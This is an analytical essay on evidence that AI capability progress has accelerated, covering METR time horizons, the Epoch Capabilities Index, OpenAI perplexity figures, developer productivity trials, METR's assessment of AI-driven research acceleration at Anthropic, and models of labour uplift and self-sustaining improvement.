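The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. But every variant changed the doubling time by less than 10%, because an error that affects every model by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

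METR may have used more skilled people on harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. These people would have finished faster than typical professionals, making the hardest tasks look shorter than they should. The horizons METR reports for recent models would then be too low, and the true acceleration would be greater than in its figures.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

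The ECI covers more ground than METR's tasks. Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, and estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model. The underlying equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a is 0.2. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is five points better scores 73%, and one that is ten points better scores 88%. Equal gains in ability therefore add less and less to the score as a benchmark fills up, and the equation corrects for this.

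It also allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. If an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark, the old and new models can be compared through their scores relative to the middling one.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, which divides the models by type instead of date, found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Reasoning models can't explain a speedup that began in April 2024, five months before they appeared,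 so either the estimated date is slightly off or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

The faster rate has held since then. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is slightly above Epoch AI's rate of 14, but the two versions may not use the same tests.

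#### Do the two series agree?

To compare the ECI with METR's horizons, one needs an exchange rate between points and doublings. If about five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon, the two rates of growth imply

12 months × 5 ÷ 8 = 7.5 months per doubling before April 2024, and

12 months × 5 ÷ 15 = 4 months per doubling afterwards.

These are close to METR's doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months. The number of ECI points per doubling is only an assumption, but a rough check supports it. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. The 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5, which is about 5.5 doublings, or 4.4 points per doubling. METR finds that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

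The levels match partly by construction, because setting the exchange rate from these models' scores makes the two series roughly agree on average. The change in pace is a better test because it doesn't depend on the exchange rate. Growth in both the ECI and the horizon sped up by a factor of about 1.9, with the horizon's doubling time falling from seven months to 3.6.

The agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, because both rate many of the same models and rely heavily on programming and other technical tasks with definite answers. If developers trained their models harder on programming, both series would rise faster even if the models were improving at the same pace as before in everything else.

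### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A flexible curve can always be bent to fit past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results they had not yet seen. It used four measures:

- the ECI, from 2022 onwards
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematical ability built from several contests and benchmarks, including FrontierMath
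- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

On each of these, Epoch AI compared a straight line with seven alternatives.

| Curve | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Progress at a constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new rate when reasoning models arrived |
| Line with at most one bend | A change of rate at a date chosen to fit the data |
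| Line with a logarithmic term | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | Infinite ability at a definite date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and measured the errors. It then added the next model and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. It also checked whether removing single observations or short stretches of data changed which curve came first.

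A burst of new releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day. The general conclusions were the same in all four.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR had earlier found that steady exponential growth fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, but that analysis ended in March 2025, only six months after the first reasoning models came out.

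WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so the benchmark may miss the abilities that developers have been training most intensively. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The result is weak evidence that progress stayed steady, but it is a reason not to assume that every ability sped up together.

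The test is the best evidence that progress accelerated, but the count of three out of four slightly overstates its strength. The mathematics index overlaps with the ECI, which also includes FrontierMath, and all three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. The best-performing curve also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models in June 2024, before OpenAI had released one.

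This result is less informative about the future, because on each measure several curves that keep getting steeper fit almost as well as two separate straight lines. Two straight lines would mean that progress sped up once and then held steady at the higher rate, while an exponential or a hyperbola would mean that it is still speeding up. These shapes lead to very different forecasts, but they look nearly alike over a year or two.

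### A different yardstick: predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on tasks at all. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well its models, once pretrained, predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text kept out of their training, taken from the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, or

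L = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would score 0.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model used on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities. The differences look small, but Pachocki reports that the model at 0.76 was the first to produce major mathematical results.

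Pretraining loss shows the sharpest acceleration of all the series. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

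But the speed-up in perplexity came almost two years after the acceleration in the ECI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity despite being almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. The two measures diverged because training a model to reason at length makes it much more capable without making it better at predicting text. The perplexity series therefore can't confirm the 2024 speed-up. It points to a second one, in pretraining, and the modest difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year suggests that overall capabilities have sped up by far less than sevenfold.

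The size of the change is also doubtful. The steep part covers less than a year, and all 13 models come from one company. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI trends, suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI concedes the test text is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

OpenAI may also not have adjusted its figures for a change in how it divides text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. The newer method tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI made no adjustment, GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-4 by more than the figures show, and the contrast with 2026 is exaggerated. But the 2024 change could not by itself have caused a sudden drop two years later.

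Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of the text is unpredictable even in principle. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. OpenAI expects gains to get smaller near the floor while each one matters more, so even a slowdown in this measure would be hard to interpret.

### A single step or a lasting change

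The faster rise in ECI scores after 2024 has lasted nearly two years, too long for a single jump to explain. This counts against the sceptical argument that reasoning was a one-off improvement. If reasoning had raised scores only once, the ECI would then have returned to its earlier rate of 6 to 8 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, so at that rate the best model in September 2026 would have scored about 153 to 156. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's page on the model, which is a rise of about 14 points a year.

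The faster trend could still fade as reinforcement learning becomes more expensive to expand, unless better methods or pretraining take over. Reinforcement learning used little computation at first, so developers could increase it tenfold without spending much more on training overall. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, another tenfold increase becomes very expensive. Judging by the perplexity figures, pretraining seems to have begun contributing again.

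The same question came up when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd considered four possible explanations for Mythos's unusually strong results: they were a fluke, Anthropic had used an exceptional amount of computation, the model had learned general skills that make ever longer tasks possible, or AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He favoured the first two, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model, and Anthropic couldn't increase model size that much every few months.

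Since then, some evidence has pointed to a lasting change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. But that is one company's index, and neither Epoch AI's public index nor METR's doubling time shows a second change of that size.

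### Tasks that are easy to grade

METR scores its tasks automatically, so every task must have a result that a program can check. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the tasks too artificial to show much about real work. METR acknowledges several of the differences he lists: its tasks rarely require value judgements, involve no other people, rarely require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and rarely penalise a single mistake heavily. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

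This objection is a strong reason not to read the horizon as a measure of how much work AI can take over, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. If every model's horizon were a tenth as long on messy tasks, Opus 4.6 would manage 72 minutes instead of 12 hours, but the doubling time would be the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, messy work would lag tidy work by about a year. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other kinds of task, with very different horizons.

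The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work is quite possibly widening, which would make the trend misleading. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so developers have improved models most on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

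METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgement lags behind their programming, but a single round of tests can't show how fast it is improving. Repeating the tests on later models would give the first good evidence of whether the speed-up extends beyond work that is easy to check.

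### Benchmarks built around current models

New benchmarks usually leave out questions that existing models already answer. Scores therefore start close to zero and soon reach the middle range, where a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. This could happen with every new benchmark even if the pace of progress never changed, so steep early gains on a recent benchmark are poor evidence of acceleration.

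The ECI and METR's horizons partly avoid the problem by linking old and new tests. METR's original set combined 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds with longer ones, up to research problems on which experts need about eight hours to make progress. But the links can introduce errors. If researchers overestimate how long the newest and hardest tasks take people, each new model will appear to have improved more than it did. Only five of 31 long tasks were properly timed, so this could go unnoticed.

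Developers can also target well-known benchmarks in training. METR limits this by keeping most of its tasks private, though developers can still train on similar ones. WeirdML V2 may be an example of how scores change when developers have less reason to target a benchmark.

### Units without a fixed meaning

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to using human working time as a measure of difficulty because tasks that take people a long time need not be hard for a machine. William Shanks spent years calculating digits of π, but a computer that can produce them can't necessarily do every job that takes years. METR excludes long strings of small, separable jobs for a similar reason, treating a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. On the kinds of task METR tests, the logistic curve shows that longer tasks are harder for models on average,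 so time is a reasonable guide there. But it gives no common scale for different kinds of work, such as programming and teaching.

ECI points have even less meaning outside the index. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have chosen any other two numbers. Different numbers would stretch or shift the whole scale and leave any acceleration in place, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others can remove it. For example, if a new index counted every point gained after April 2024 as half a point, growth would be 8 points a year before that date and 7.5 after it.

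Epoch AI did not design its scale to produce a bend in 2024 and had no reason to. METR's scale, which uses a very different unit, bends at about the same time. These are fair reasons to think the bend is not just a product of how the scale was chosen. But "twice as fast" describes movement along a particular scale and does not mean that AI gained twice as much intelligence each year.

The horizon's doubling time may also shorten even if the underlying skills improve steadily. Todd reports a common argument that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to continue for several months, so going from one month to two would require less new skill than going from one hour to two. A reader of his essay replied that junior programmers who can complete a feature in a few weeks aren't necessarily ready to direct a project that lasts for years. If the reader is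 right, long tasks require new abilities, and a shorter doubling time on those tasks would be stronger evidence that the underlying skills are improving faster.

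## Trials and company records of AI speeding up AI research

Benchmark scores can show that models are improving faster, but not why. One possible cause is that AI has begun to help build AI. That would matter more than a burst of spending, because each better model could help produce the next one sooner. Researchers have looked for this effect in trials with programmers and in AI companies' internal records.

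### A trial with experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools. As IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes, 16 developers took part, all with years of experience on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and change). Each listed tasks from their normal work, from fixing bugs to adding features. METR then chose at random which tasks they could do with any AI tools they liked and which they had to do without AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they took.

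The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. They listed the tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they couldn't save the easy ones for AI.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

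Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study could not properly explain this gap. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared the assistant to a button that might solve the whole problem at once and that people enjoy pressing even when it rarely works. He also blamed social media for distracting people. If using AI is more pleasant than writing code by hand, the time may seem shorter.

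The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little to their knowledge, and far better models have since replaced the ones they used. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. Its finding that people misjudge their own speed is more likely to remain true, and it matters for Anthropic because staff there have made similar estimates of their own speed.

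### Why the follow-up was inconclusive

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

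METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30 to 50% of those who joined told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, using it saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, such tasks make up only a third of those that remain, and the measured saving falls to 17%.

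Task times had also become harder to measure, because a developer who switches between several AI agents running at once can't easily say how long any one task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment because a trial that forbids AI for some tasks no longer attracts a representative sample of programmers or tasks.

The trials suggest that AI went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up somewhat, but they aren't enough to measure the speedup. The 2025 result fits an assumption behind later estimates, that AI did little to speed up skilled programmers early that year.

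### What Anthropic reported about itself

AI companies' records cover much more work than any trial, but a company's output can rise without its research getting faster. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Economists often estimate the value of such a rise with a Cobb–Douglas formula, which assumes that output depends on several inputs and that more of one can partly make up for less of another. If researchers once divided their time equally between code and everything else, the formula is

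research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

That estimate could easily be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. If 1.8 is a fair middle value, Anthropic's real increase was about 4.4-fold, and research output rose 2.1-fold. Some of the new code may also be of little use. The economist Tom Cunningham uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for extras that people add only because AI has made them easy. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI gave no help with reading, planning or analysing results.

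In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

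The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

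In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk in February. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

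### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of a much longer investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about 2.5 people working full-time, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews there. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

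According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic let METR study benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and employee surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

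#### How much faster

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

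| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

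The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about which analysis to use. Some reasonable choices lower the estimate to 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration.

METR's figure of 1.9 also depends heavily on a few models that nobody outside the developer can test. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Their scores probably account for most of the rise from the 1.7 in the Haiku system card. A developer may also choose which unfinished models to score and when, so internal results form a less regular series than public releases.

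The estimate of 1.4 with all developers included is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did, in which case comparing them understates its progress. Naam's simpler explanation, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which is easier than leading because a follower already knows what is possible. With Anthropic at the front in late 2026, catching up will probably soon no longer explain its pace if it is still improving as fast.

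METR also cautions that AECI may overstate the gain in less orderly work, because it covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

#### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the index is growing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

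The timing complicates this account. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when scores sped up in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. If METR is right, either those other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, keeping the pace near twice the old rate, or the pace should have risen further during the year. A growth rate averaged over the whole year can't show which happened. METR may have good evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted it.

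People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet replace them. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would become more important soon.

Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, those with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Developers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even though they were estimating the time for single tasks, which is much easier.

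#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the redacted evidence. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain unsure how to combine it.

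Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety threshold.

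His reason for secrecy is plausible, but the secrecy means outsiders can only partly check the AECI figures and can't check the argument that AI caused most of the rise. METR's conclusion is best treated as the judgement of well-informed outsiders who disagreed somewhat among themselves.

Later work may be easier to publish. In October, Anthropic gave a separate six-person METR team access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The team can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

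### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective work by much more than two. Cotra estimates this factor, called the labour uplift, at about ten.

1. **Better methods must do all the accelerating.** Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. To double the total, they must therefore improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.
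2. **Researchers also need experiments.** They have to test ideas on computers, so speeding up the people alone gives a smaller gain. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas formula. Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, and making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. **Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.** Each further improvement takes more work, and the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about ten.

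She uses "tenfold" to mean that researchers would read, think and write ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less than this speedup, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The calculation behind her first step is simple. If better methods normally supply a share s of all progress, they must speed up by a factor of

1 + 1/s

to double the total. Half of all progress gives a factor of 3, and two thirds gives 2.5. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the share is only about 41% on a logarithmic scale, and the factor is nearly 3.5.

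The result depends heavily on how much acceleration one starts with. The table uses METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, along with three assumptions: better methods normally supply half of all progress, labour and experiments have equal weight, and ideas have not yet become harder to find.

| Overall pace relative to before | Required speed-up in better methods | Required labour uplift |
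|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 6.0 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 17.6 times |

METR's report does not rule out any of the four starting values, so the measurement of progress alone accounts for an eightfold difference in the required uplift.

The weight given to labour matters nearly as much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Cotra thanks for help with her modelling, has suggested 0.55, which lowers the sixfold figure to about fivefold. A weight of 0.3 would raise it to nearly twentyfold, because faster thinking would then add little without more experiments. If extra labour can't substitute for experiments at all, no amount of it would double progress, and something else must have caused the acceleration.

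Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold productivity in the staff polls. This agreement adds little, since METR considers the polls very weak evidence and her estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The code records imply a lower uplift of roughly 2.8 for the second quarter of 2026, before any correction for longer code. If the uplift then doubled by October, as the polls suggest, it would be between five and six. That is close to the sixfold value in the table, but it assumes that the polls measure the change in productivity more accurately than its level.

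Cotra is right that doubling the speed of a company's researchers won't double its overall progress unless the company also adds computing power or other resources. The uplift needed could be tenfold, but twofold or threefold would be enough if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

### When the loop would sustain itself

AI could speed up research once, as a new laboratory instrument might, or each improvement in AI could make the next one arrive sooner. The second outcome depends on how much extra research a better model does and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

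Suppose AI's methods double in efficiency. Let h be the factor by which this raises the useful labour that AI provides, α the weight of labour in research, and d the factor by which the next doubling is harder than the last. If AI does most of the research and experimental computing power stays fixed, the next doubling takes

d ÷ h^α

times as long as the last. The loop sustains itself when this number is below 1, or in other words when h^α is greater than d.

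If useful labour doubles each time and has a weight of one half, research becomes √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. When each doubling is 1.2 times as hard as the one before, doublings take 12 months, then about 10, then about 9. When each is 1.6 times as hard, they take 12 months, then about 14, then about 15. AI speeds up research in both cases, but the process accelerates on its own only in the first.

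AI can speed up progress for years without meeting this condition, as long as companies keep adding computing power. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Showing that would require evidence that each round of improvement takes less time than the last, after allowing for growth in staff and computing power.

Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test each change publicly, is one of the few projects with good records of both research effort and results. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated that doubling the total research effort on Stockfish produced only about 0.8 doublings in its efficiency. A self-sustaining loop needs at least one. The estimate is close enough to that threshold that AI research, which has had inventions as important as the transformer, could fall on either side.

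METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times, and it is not confident that it found them all. Anthropic redacted METR's detailed analysis, so outsiders can't tell how much room for improvement METR saw or which constraints it considered. AECI scores can't yet show whether the rate of progress is still rising, because a year of scores from a handful of models could fit a steady higher rate about as well as a rising one.

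### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures for how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own work. In September 2026, OpenAI released results for January to July, and in November it added later months, with a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people up to about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks that take up to about nine. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for failures caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or faulty tools. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's time horizons are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

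Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a project, whereas researchers at OpenAI already know theirs. Naam acknowledges METR's estimate that experts who know the project could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten would shrink the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about three- and fourfold, or about two doublings. At METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, performance on real work would then be six or seven months behind the benchmark, instead of about a year and a half.

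A fixed delay would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend in METR's measurements implies. Four months is a short period, and researchers probably give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. That would hold down the measured success rate, just as the developers in METR's trial reduced the measured speed-up by choosing which tasks to submit.

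Other figures from the same company look much better. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, which multiplied their odds of success by 2.8. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about 30%, so such a rise corresponds to a sevenfold increase in the time horizon. The doubling time would be about two and a half months, shorter than METR's.

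This estimate assumes that success falls with task length at OpenAI as it does on METR's tests, and that the shape of that curve has not changed. Naam's figures suggest that it may have. Agents may have become much better at occasionally finishing long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Occasional success helps a researcher who can quickly recognise a good result a lot, but leaving an agent unsupervised requires dependability.

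Google's and OpenAI's figures cover real work, which no benchmark does, but they are of little use for measuring acceleration because Google's data are from only one period and OpenAI's mix of tasks can change from month to month.

### Spending as a rival explanation

According to Naam's summary of their work, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed.

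This seems to contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI companies also spend money on researchers, computing power for experiments, and the data and practice tasks used in training. METR also had data on staff numbers and experiments, but the public version of its report doesn't give enough detail to test whether growth in these inputs explains the acceleration.

In Cotra's own model, extra researchers and computing power could explain much of the speedup. If Anthropic had twice as many equally good researchers as its earlier growth would have given it, and twice the computing power for experiments, its methods would improve twice as fast, with the two inputs weighted equally. If better methods supply half of all progress, overall progress would then be 1.5 times as fast without any help from AI. That is more than the 1.4 times METR estimates with all developers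 included, and it would account for over half of the extra growth in METR's main estimate of 1.9 times.

The real effect of such spending would probably be smaller, because a company that doubles its staff must train the new people and divide up the work. METR, which saw evidence that Imas and Garicano did not, still judged AI to be the main cause by October. Without that evidence, outsiders can't say which account is right. A useful test would need figures on how fast each input grew before and after October 2025, which Anthropic could publish without describing its methods.

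The effects of AI and of spending are also hard to separate in principle. Running AI agents costs money, so a company that uses more of them will record higher research spending even if the agents caused all of the improvement in its research. Counting this spending as an input is correct accounting, but it doesn't show that the company would have made the same progress by spending the money on people or experiments.

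### Can unreliable agents make researchers ten times as fast?

METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve twice as fast doesn't directly conflict with the short horizons recorded at OpenAI and Google. A laboratory can progress faster even when its agents can't do long jobs reliably, as long as people can correct the agents' mistakes with little effort. A tenfold uplift is much harder to reconcile with those records.

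Take a three-hour task, in the middle of the range where OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time. Suppose that the researcher needs 15 minutes to give instructions and check the result, and does the whole job by hand when the agent fails. On average, the task then takes

15 + 0.54 × 180 = 112 minutes of the researcher's time

instead of 180, which is a speed-up of 1.6. If a second attempt has the same chance of success, the average drops to about 76 minutes, a speed-up of 2.4. To save nine tenths of the time, the researcher would have to spend no more than 18 minutes per task. With 15 minutes of instructions and checking, the agent could fail less than 2% of the time.

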